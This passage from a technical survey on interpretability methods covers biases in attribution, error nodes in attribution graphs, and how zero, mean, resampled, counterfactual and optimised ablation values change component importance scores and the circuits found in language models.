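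She then gradually removed the biases from two networks while training them to match their original outputs. VGG-16 recovered fully, and ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, recovered more than 99% of its performance. Without biases, gradient times input is complete, so she could test whether completeness improves explanations. ResNet-50's signed attribution maps became more accurate, but the best maps of importance, which ignore sign, did not improve. She concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

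Her explanation for the signs is that biases let a network represent a quantity with a unit whose output falls as the quantity rises. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(10 − x) and the next layer subtracts the result from 10. For x = 3, the unit outputs 7 and the network outputs 3. The unit's share is −7 and the later bias gets +10, so a map of the unit's layer shows negative evidence where the input contributed positively. An analyst can ignore the bias if only the location of the evidence matters, but not if its sign or size does. Retraining also produces a different network, whose maps may not explain the original.

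### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how features inside a language model contribute to one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. They also fixed the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt, which makes each feature's input a linear function of earlier features.

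The graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and output scores. The edge from one feature to another equals the first feature's strength times a fixed weight, so it is gradient times input, with features as the inputs. Ameisen and colleagues state that a feature's *pre-activation*, its value before the nonlinearity, is the sum of its incoming edges.

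None of the four kinds of nodes represents a bias. The published transcoder equations contain no bias terms either, so the sum is consistent with them. But many transcoders have encoder and decoder biases, and so do some language models. In that case the full sum is

pre-activation = incoming edges + the feature's encoder bias + contributions from earlier decoder biases and the model's own biases.

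Suppose a transcoder rebuilds the vector (5, 2), and a later feature reads it with weights (2, 1) and an encoder bias of −4. Three of the decoder biases from the earlier discussion of sparse autoencoders give these edges:

| Decoder bias | Edge for x1 | Edge for x2 | From the decoder bias | Encoder bias | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
| (3, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 8 |
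| (4, 1), the mean | 2 | 1 | 9 | −4 | 8 |

The decoder bias acts as a baseline, because each edge measures a feature's effect relative to the feature being off. This baseline is learned during training and isn't shown in the graph. Two transcoders that reconstruct the same activations perfectly can therefore give different edges.

Leaving the constants out of the graph also affects rankings. Before scoring a node's influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each target and scale them to add up to 1. In the second row, the x1 feature gets 67% of the influence on its target without the constants, but 25% if the graph includes them as nodes.

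Later work has mostly kept the original format. The edge formula in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, multiplies a decoder vector, a fixed linear map and an encoder vector, with no bias term. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, another library, lists features, error nodes and input tokens as sources. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states that each pre-activation is "exactly the sum of its incoming attributions", although its graphs have no bias or error nodes. That can be true only if the constants are zero or the pre-activation excludes them. An analyst can check this by subtracting the sum of the edges from the pre-activation, and can show any remainder as a separate bias node.

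Wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP's output, Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as a fixed vector with its own node in the graph. This error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so within one graph it behaves like a bias. Unlike a bias, it differs from prompt to prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the error terms as unique to the given input.

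With the errors added back, the replacement exactly reproduces the model's activations and outputs on that prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, reports checking this match. The check can reveal coding mistakes, but a match is little evidence of the explanation's quality, because the error terms would guarantee one even for a very poor transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Their *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. Their *completeness score* gives partial credit for nodes whose direct inputs are mostly not errors. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders at each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. This completeness score is different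 from the attribution rule called completeness, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the word in a third sense, for the weighted share of edges that come from features an analyst has grouped. A graph can satisfy the attribution rule and still score badly on the other two measures, because an error node counts towards the total without explaining anything.

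Errors can hide the whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from. The amount of error can also be informative. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the influence of error nodes as one signal for detecting faulty reasoning.

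Treating the error as a constant is also accurate only for the unchanged prompt. If an analyst changes an earlier feature, the real error generally changes too, but the replacement keeps it fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of such changes in the replacement and in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew over the following layers.

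## Ablation: zero, the mean, a resampled value or the best constant

An attribution estimates how much a component contributed to an output, and an ablation tests this directly by replacing the component's value. The replacement value has the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. Researchers commonly use five kinds of replacement value.

### Five replacement values

Take one component, such as an attention head, and write its output on input x as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over a dataset and δ(x) is the part that varies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero ablation, which removes both parts, with mean ablation, which removes only δ(x). The other methods fit the same scheme:

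| Ablation | Replacement value | What happens to the constant part μ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | It disappears |
| Mean | The average over a dataset | It stays |
| Resample | The component's value on a random other input | It stays, with the other input's variation added |
| Counterfactual | The component's value on an altered version of the same input | It stays, with everything else the two versions share |
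| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least | The best constant takes its place |

Zero ablation assumes that a component with nothing to contribute would output zero. This is reasonable for a ReLU unit that is off on most inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that it is also reasonable for networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a missing value. They warn that dropout also spreads each computation over many components, which makes a network harder to decompose.

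Mean ablation assumes instead that later layers rely on μ whatever the input. Resample ablation keeps that assumption but uses only values that the component actually produces. In counterfactual ablation, the researcher decides what counts as background by choosing the altered input. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the altered version might change the names but keep the grammar and setting. Optimal ablation assumes nothing about μ and searches for the best constant.

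Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is *partial*, because the altered input still depends on the original. Adding random noise to a component is also partial, because the original value is still in the sum. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL assigned the right answers to factual prompts an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the tokens that name the subject lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing them with a learned constant lowered it to 8.7%, presumably because the noise left some information about the subject.

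### The example unit under each replacement

The example unit computes ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4) on the inputs (3, 0), (3, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2). The table gives the average squared change in its output when a researcher ablates one input and leaves the other alone:

| Replacement | Ablating x1 | Ablating x2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30 | 2 | 15:1 |
| The mean (4 for x1, 1 for x2) | 4 | 1 | 4:1 |
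| The value from a random input | 8 | 2 | 4:1 |
| The other possible value (a counterfactual) | 16 | 4 | 4:1 |
| The best constant | 4 | 1 | 4:1 |

The unit's output has a variance of 5, of which x1 accounts for 4 and x2 for 1. Mean ablation gives exactly these shares. Zeroing x2 gives 2, because the average squared value of x2 is its variance of 1 plus its squared mean of 1.

Zeroing x1 turns the unit off on all four inputs. The score of 30 is therefore the average squared output, and any ablation that turned the unit off would get the same score. That average includes the part of the output that varies with x2, so the score doesn't measure x1 alone.

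Resampling doubles the scores from mean ablation. Half the time the random input has the same x1 and the output doesn't change. Otherwise x1 changes by 2 and the output by 4, so the average squared change is 8. The counterfactual in the table always swaps 3 for 5 and 5 for 3, which doubles the score again. It also reveals the original value, since x1 must have been 5 if the replacement is 3. If the counterfactual changed only x2, the score for x1 would be 0.

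Of the five methods, only zero ablation gives scores that depend on where the analyst has put the origin. If the unit's inputs are measured from their mean, zero ablation becomes mean ablation. The same ambiguity affects attention heads in GPT-2, where an analyst can move a head's value bias into the attention module's output bias without changing the model's predictions. Zeroing the head removes the value bias before the move but leaves it in place afterwards, so the same head can get different zero-ablation scores in two equivalent models.

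### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson argue that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. *Deletion* removes information that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* introduces false information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with information from other components. Researchers measuring a component's importance want to measure the effect of deletion alone.

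They illustrate the difference with a two-label classifier that relies entirely on one component to choose the label. Without that component's information, the network should assign each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured as the KL divergence from the original prediction, would then be about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from an input with the other label, the network assigns the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite. Both cases remove the same information, so the additional loss must come from spoofing.

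Their remedy is to use the least harmful constant. Let g(a) be the difference between the model's original output and its output with the component fixed at a, averaged over all inputs in the task. The best constant a\* minimizes g(a), and g(a\*) is the component's *ablation loss gap*. Because g measures difference from the model's own output rather than from the correct answers, no ablated model can score better than the original.

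The proof that no other total ablation does less damage is short:

1. A total ablation replaces the component with some value A, which may be random but is independent of the input.
2. Because of this independence, the cases in which A happens to equal a contain the same mix of inputs as the whole task. Their average loss is therefore g(a).
3. The overall loss is the average of g(A) over the possible values of A. None of these is below g(a\*), so their average isn't either.

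Zero and mean ablation are special cases where A is constant, and resample ablation is the special case where A follows the component's own distribution. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because step 2 fails when the replacement depends on the input. In the example, the counterfactual that changes only x2 gives x1 a score of 0, below the best constant's score of 4.

The proof establishes which replacement does the least damage, but not whether the remaining damage comes only from deleting information. On that question, Li and Janson argue that if two replacements both carry no information about the input, missing information can't explain why one does more damage than the other. They accept that some spoofing may remain, because if a component always sends strong, exact information, there may be no value that later layers would treat as "unknown".

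### When the best constant is the mean

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the loss is the squared change in output and the rest of the network is affine in the component. Suppose the output is m·a + c, where a is the component's value and m and c may vary with the input. Replacing a with a constant k changes the output by m(k − a). If m is independent of a, the average squared change is the average of m² times the average of (k − a)², and the mean of a minimises the second factor. The mean and the best constant tie in the example because the unit stays on and m is always 2 for x1 and 1 for x2.

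If a value a is multiplied by m and the two are related, the best constant to replace a with is its average weighted by m². Suppose a unit computes x1·x2 and receives only the inputs (3, 0) and (5, 2). Replacing x1 with its mean of 4 changes the second output from 10 to 8. Replacing x1 with 5 leaves both outputs unchanged, because x1 affects the output only when x2 is 2, and x1 is then always 5. An attention head similarly multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the text, so the mean may not be the best constant even before the signal reaches a ReLU.

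A nonlinearity can make these ablations differ even more. In the small network from the start, two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where x is 1 or −1. Let the output be their sum, which is always 1. The mean of x is 0, a value that x never takes, and it turns both units off. Mean ablation therefore changes the output from 1 to 0, which suggests that x is essential. Replacing x with 1, with −1 or with its value on a random input leaves the output at 1. This is the better result because the output doesn't depend on the sign of x.

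A replacement value that never occurs is not necessarily a problem, though. In the main example, x1 is always 3 or 5, and replacing it with its mean of 4 does no harm. Li and Janson point out that the components of a network nearly determine one another, so almost any intervention creates a combination the network has never produced. Whether that is a problem depends on how later layers respond to the combination.

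### The indirect-object test

There is no formula for the best constant in a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with *indirect object identification*, the task of completing prompts like the one about Mary and John with the right name. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with other names chosen at random.

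| Ablation | Average loss gap | Best constant's gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

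If the argument about spoofing is right, then for the median component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation is unrelated to the component's importance. Judging by the medians, resampling typically does a little under twice as much damage as mean ablation, close to the factor of two in the example.

The last column is weaker evidence. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier measures, and the best constant ranks components most like it. But they also think the best constant may be more accurate, and if it is, perfect agreement would not be the goal. The two methods give similar gaps for the median component but very different ones for a few components, so the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average gap for the best constant. A head that passes names along would probably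 pass on a wrong name under counterfactual ablation, which is more misleading than a constant.

The model's input always begins with the same padding token, whose activations are identical for every prompt. Because this token can serve as an attention sink, Li and Janson left its activations unchanged, even under zero ablation. Their zero-ablation scores therefore exclude any damage from deleting these constant activations.

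They also took a separate mean at each position in the prompt. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the "mean" there would be that prompt's own activation and would carry information about it. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

The same idea applies to whole layers. Researchers often read a provisional prediction from a middle layer by applying the model's output matrix to that layer's activation. Li and Janson note that this amounts to zero ablation of every later layer, which also discards the constants those layers would have added. They instead replaced the outputs of the later attention layers with learned constants and let the later MLPs run. In GPT-2 XL, the loss with this method fell below 0.01 at around layer 35. The *tuned lens*, a learned affine map from a middle layer to the last one, did not get that low at any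 layer.

### Peak activation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose replacing a neuron's value with its most common value, which they call its *peak*. They suggest that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant, and moves away from that value when it detects something. To find the peak, they sort the neuron's values into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin.

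The "neurons" here are the coordinates of an attention head's output, before the output matrix. In RoBERTa, most had a single peak near zero, but a minority did not, and at least one had two peaks on either side of zero. For a two-peaked neuron, the mean can fall in the gap between the peaks. Peak ablation would choose a value the neuron actually takes, and in the network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this would correctly show no damage.

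To test the method, Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models, 10% at a time. The table gives the share of correct predictions with half of the neurons ablated:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 29.9% |
| Mistral 7B (text) | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 27.0% |
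| RoBERTa Large (text) | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 24.8% |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

The peak did best in the text models, though its lead over the mean was small. But with 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, the peak scored 6.4%, below the mean at 10.5% and zero at 11.2%. In the image model, the random choice of neurons mattered more than the choice between peak, mean and zero. Resampling did badly partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, which differ far more from the test data than another prompt from the same task would.

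Li and Janson's reasoning implies that a constant that does less damage is a better estimate of deletion, so these results support using the peak rather than the mean in text models. But random pruning can't show whether using the peak ranks neurons by importance more accurately. The peak also isn't guaranteed to be close to the best constant. In the example, x1 has two equally common values, and replacing it with either gives an average squared change of 8, twice that of the mean. Choosing each neuron's peak separately may also give a combination of values that no input produces.

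### Can an optimised constant repair the model?

An optimised constant carries information about the task, though none about the individual input. If a removed component usually pushes the output in some direction, gradient descent can build that push into the constant. More seriously, it can find a value that brings another mechanism into use. Li and Janson list this second problem as a limitation of their method, but think it unlikely in a complex task because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity.

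However, their test task has backup mechanisms. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small that help copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that take over when those three are removed. In the intact model, the score for the right name exceeds the score for the other name by 2.57. Removing the three main heads lowers this margin by only 0.28. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A small loss after ablation therefore does not prove that a component was unused. Backups can hide damage under any replacement, but a search for the least harmful constant would favour values that activate them.

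Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether substituting constants improves a model. They kept the 26 heads of a published circuit for the same task, ablated all the others, and looked at prompts on which the full model chooses the wrong name. An accurate explanation should reproduce those mistakes. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce a mistake gives the correct answer.

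| Replacement for the other heads | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value from an altered prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Best constant | 100% | 10.0% |

With the best constants, the circuit failed to reproduce nine in ten of the model's mistakes and gave the correct answer instead. The mean did almost as badly, so most of the correction comes from replacing the heads' outputs with a constant, and optimising that constant adds a little. This makes sense if the mistakes come from the ablated heads responding to particular words, since any constant removes those responses. Preserving mistakes would also have improved the fit of the best constants very little, because only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to fit them contained one.

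The result held only partly on a second task, in which a small model predicts argument names in Python documentation. A circuit found by hand reproduced 42.5% of the model's mistakes with the best constants and 35.8% with the mean. Two of three circuits found automatically reproduced fewer mistakes with the best constants than with the mean.

### When the constant is the object of study

Suppose x2 were 1 on every input to the example unit. Replacing it with its mean, a resampled value or the best constant would change nothing, so it would score as irrelevant under all three methods. Setting it to zero would lower the unit's output by 1. Zero ablation is the only one of the five methods that can detect a component whose whole contribution is constant. The contribution of LLaMA2-7B's massive activations is almost entirely constant.

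*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation on similar grounds. It tests what happens to a model's mathematical reasoning when a group of heads is switched off completely, and treats the result only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. The prompts also vary so much in length and content that it is hard to say which average to use for mean ablation. In a pilot with mean ablation, removing five heads that had emerged during reasoning training lowered the score on a competition test from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five heads from the base model.

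The pilot is a weak argument against using the mean, however. The two groups may vary in equally useful ways, and then any difference under zero ablation would come from their constants. Running both ablations would help separate the effect of the constants from that of the variation. When the rest of the network is affine, the zero-ablation score minus the mean-ablation score is the square of the constant's effect, as with x2 in the example (2 − 1 = 1). The difference of 26 for x1 has no such simple interpretation, because zeroing x1 pushes the unit below its threshold.

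### How often the choice matters

Several recent comparisons found little difference between zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated sets of components on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For sets of attention heads and whole MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For sets of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons. Their conclusions held under both methods, though the neuron sets looked more specific to their own tasks under mean ablation. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by 36.1 percentage points more than removing another task's set under mean ablation, and by 29.4 points more under zero ablation.

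*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were most important for a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing their outputs with zeros lowered accuracy by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3 points, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a few heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the heads' output on an ordinary sum.

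These experiments removed very important components and measured accuracy, which can't show how much further a bad replacement pushes the output once the answer is wrong. Li and Janson measured the whole output distribution and ablated one component at a time. Most of these components had small effects, so the choice of replacement value could affect the results much more.

The choice of replacement value can also matter when a researcher removes many unimportant components at once. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The paper attributes this to zero ablation also removing the common signal that an irrelevant component adds to the residual stream, which can disturb relevant components later on. The replacement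 value can also change how attribution methods rank. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when the replacement values came from another input did much worse when the replacement was zero.

Even the damage from mean ablation may reflect the size of the change rather than lost content. Mean ablation changes a component's output by μ − a(x). To test how much damage any change of that size would do at the same place, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, shuffled the coordinates of the change, which keeps its length but breaks its connection to what the component computed. In the example, mean ablation of x1 adds 1 or −1 to x1. The shuffled version adds the same number to x2 instead, and the average squared change in output falls from 4 to 1, so most of the original damage depended on which input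 changed.

In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change did. In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with another kind of layer, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero, partly because removing one of its blocks lowers accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point on average. However, removing all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision model did between 3.7 and 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals, far more than shuffled changes of the same size. The blocks therefore carry content that the model needs, but replacing them with their means one at a time hardly reveals it.

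## How the choice changes which circuit is found

Ablating one component shows how much the output depends on it. In circuit discovery, researchers look for a small part of the network that can still do a task when they ablate everything else. Most of the network then runs on replacement values, so the choice of those values can affect the result much more than when only one component is ablated.

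### How the search works

Researchers treat the network as a graph whose *nodes* are usually attention heads and MLPs. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, each node can influence every later one, and an *edge* is one such connection. Ablating a node changes what all later nodes receive from it, while ablating an edge changes what just one of them receives.

The ACDC algorithm (Conmy et al., 2023) starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. It ablates one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the output barely changes. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all edges together. It multiplies the difference between an activation and its replacement value by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input with the replacement value as the baseline, so an activation that equals its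 replacement value scores exactly zero.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in their replacement values, in whether they ablated nodes or edges, and in which token positions they ablated, among other things.

### The faithfulness ratio and the empty circuit

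The usual score for a circuit is its *faithfulness*, the share of the network's behaviour that survives when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Let m measure performance, for example as the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

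where the *empty circuit* is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that performs as well as the whole network scores 1, and one that performs no better than the empty circuit scores 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same ratio, as do Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

With mean ablation, the empty circuit runs on constants alone: every component outputs its average whatever the prompt, so the network gives the same answer every time. Marks and colleagues describe m(empty) as the model's "prior" performance, when it has information about the task but not the particular input. Zero ablation removes those averages too. Zeroing the embeddings and every component's output in GPT-2 leaves only the learned shift of the final LayerNorm, and the model favours common words in every context.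 With counterfactual ablation, the empty circuit is the network's run on the altered prompt.

The replacement values therefore affect the ratio in two ways. They determine m(empty), which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and they stand in for the missing components in m(circuit). The example unit, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4), outputs 8 on the input (5, 2). If x1 and x2 come from two separate components, the scores are:

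| Replacement values | Empty circuit | Keeping only x1 | Keeping only x2 | Faithfulness of x1 | Faithfulness of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| The mean, (4, 1) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Values from the input (3, 0) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 33% |

With zero ablation, x2 seems useless by itself because the unit stays off without x1.

The original study of indirect object identification used a simpler score, m(circuit) divided by m(model), which does not subtract the empty circuit's score. By this score, the mean-ablated empty circuit in the example would get 63% without reading any input. Leaving out the subtraction matters little when m compares two names, since a constant answer should favour the right name no more often than the wrong one. On other tasks, a constant answer can score very well. One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted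 from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* reports that accuracy on this task rose to 100% when zero ablation had removed nearly the whole network, probably because a network that always answers "99" is always right. With accuracy as m, the empty circuit would then score at least as well as the model, making the ratio meaningless.

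### Does a constant component belong to the mechanism?

Only zero ablation can detect a component whose whole contribution is constant, so mean ablation drops such a component from the circuit, while zero ablation keeps it if the output depends on it. If the −4 in the example came from a third component instead of a bias, setting that component to zero would raise the output on (5, 2) from 8 to 12.

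Miller and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny transformer whose mechanism they knew exactly, because a tool called Tracr had compiled its weights from a program. At each position, the transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". On an edge from the input to an attention head, the only information the program uses is each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact while zero ablation destroys it.

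Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, but the three search algorithms they tested used resampled values or approximated their effect, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

One argument for leaving constant components out of the circuit is that they can't explain why the model answers "John" on one prompt and "Mary" on another. Zero ablation can also keep a component only because later layers fail without a constant they normally receive, even if the constant has nothing to do with the task.

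However, the model may be unable to do the task without the component. Also, a component is constant only relative to a set of prompts. Every prompt for indirect object identification should be completed with a name, so a head that signals "a name comes next" looks constant on those prompts, though it would vary over ordinary text. A circuit without that head describes how the model chooses between two names, but not how it completes the sentence. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that decision for granted.

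Taking the mean over ordinary text may be a better way to include that decision. The head's output on the task's prompts would then differ from its mean, so the search could keep the head, while the mean would still include constants common to all text. However, the replacement values would be less typical of the task's prompts and might disrupt later layers more.

A circuit can leave out constants and still not be specific to its task. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that the circuits for all six of their tasks shared 17 components (14 MLPs and three attention heads, one of which was an attention sink). Their form of attribution patching compares each prompt with an altered version, so a component with the same output on both would have scored zero. The sink head's output must therefore have changed between the two prompts, which fits the view of attention sinks as switches. On average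 across their five models, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

### The same circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues also retested the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The original study ablated nodes by replacing their activations with a separate mean for each token position, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than using means, though the difference was statistically significant only when nodes were ablated. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Ablating edges at specific token positions matches the published hypothesis most closely, and the median score for that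 method was well over 100%.

The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. This is expected because a mean over one prompt is just a resampled value, and a mean over a few prompts still contains some of their individual variation. In the example, replacing x1 with its average over n random inputs gives a mean squared change in the output of 4(1 + 1/n), which is 8 for one input, about 4.6 for seven, and approaches 4 as n grows. The original study used about seven prompts for each sentence template, so its means were probably still noisy.

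The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. The original study averaged the preference over all prompts before dividing. Dividing for each prompt before averaging gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, which makes the denominator almost zero.

Zero ablation can give a circuit a misleadingly high score because it removes components that contribute negatively to the answer. In the three-component version of the example, a circuit of x1 and x2 scores 150% under zero ablation because the third component's −4 is removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the same effect in language models. When the researchers kept only a circuit, the share of predictions it preserved varied by thirty percentage points across zero, mean and resample ablation. Zero ablation gave the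 highest share. When they removed the circuit, the three methods differed by only seven points.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, found that faithfulness scores varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, keeping a comparison set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved accuracy well, even though removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

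Li and Subramani's results also indicate that removal tests are less sensitive to the choice of replacement. They measured how much more accuracy a model lost when they ablated a circuit than when they ablated a random set of the same size. Averaged over tasks and models, the extra loss was 56% of the original accuracy under zero ablation and 59% under mean ablation. This is probably because removing a circuit replaces only a small part of the network, while keeping only the circuit replaces almost all of it. Claims that a circuit is sufficient therefore warrant more caution than claims that it is necessary, unless the researchers tested sufficiency with several replacements.

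### Searching with different replacements

The replacement also affects which components the search finds. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (the 2024 paper described above) tested this in GPT-2 small with an algorithm that removes whole attention heads and, optionally, MLPs. One task was to predict the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With mean ablation, the algorithm removed all but two heads, making the model 33% smaller, not counting its embeddings, while accuracy stayed at 100%. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model was more than about 20% smaller.

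An earlier analysis of the acronym task suggests why. Some heads outside the known circuit passed on positional information that the circuit used, and mean ablation preserves any constant part of that information.

The smaller model still contains those constants. To remove a mean-ablated head permanently, the algorithm deletes the head's weights (about 197,000 in GPT-2 small) and adds its average output as a fixed vector of 768 numbers. The vectors for all the heads removed from a layer sum to a single vector, so the final model has two heads, twelve MLPs and, in effect, twelve new bias vectors. Describing it as "a circuit of two heads" would leave out these biases, and without them the model would be zero-ablated.

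Li and Janson compared four kinds of replacement value in GPT-2 small, using a search that learns how likely each edge is to belong to the circuit. For indirect object identification with circuits of 1,000 edges, the best constants gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual values, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampled values. The search algorithm also matters, since with counterfactual values their search found a circuit with 48% lower loss than ACDC's best circuit of comparable size.

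Li and Janson also tested circuits that other researchers had found by hand. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the handmade one for indirect object identification, and 42% lower for the task with years. With the other replacements, circuits with fewer edges than the handmade ones had losses 84 to 85% lower on the first task and 70 to 84% lower on the second. Li and Janson argue that the handmade circuits probably do contain the important components, so the other replacements must make them look worse than they are. But a more lenient test would also bring a poor circuit closer to the best one. Optimised constants can be too lenient, as in the earlier experiment where they corrected most of the model's mistakes instead of reproducing them.

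### The benchmark's comparison

MIB compares search methods on four tasks. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges, then measure the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so a smaller area is better. They also train a model to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit, which lets them check directly whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. On that test, a perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5.

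The table shows attribution patching with three replacements:

| Replacement used in the search | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Best constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
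| None (random ranking) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual values gave the best result in the first three columns. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because they also used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits. In the last column, the only one that does not depend on an ablation at evaluation time, the mean and the best constant did slightly better, though that column covers only one small model. Still, the benchmark does not establish that counterfactual values find more accurate circuits. Its results fit the Tracr experiment's lesson that a search does best when the test uses the same replacement.

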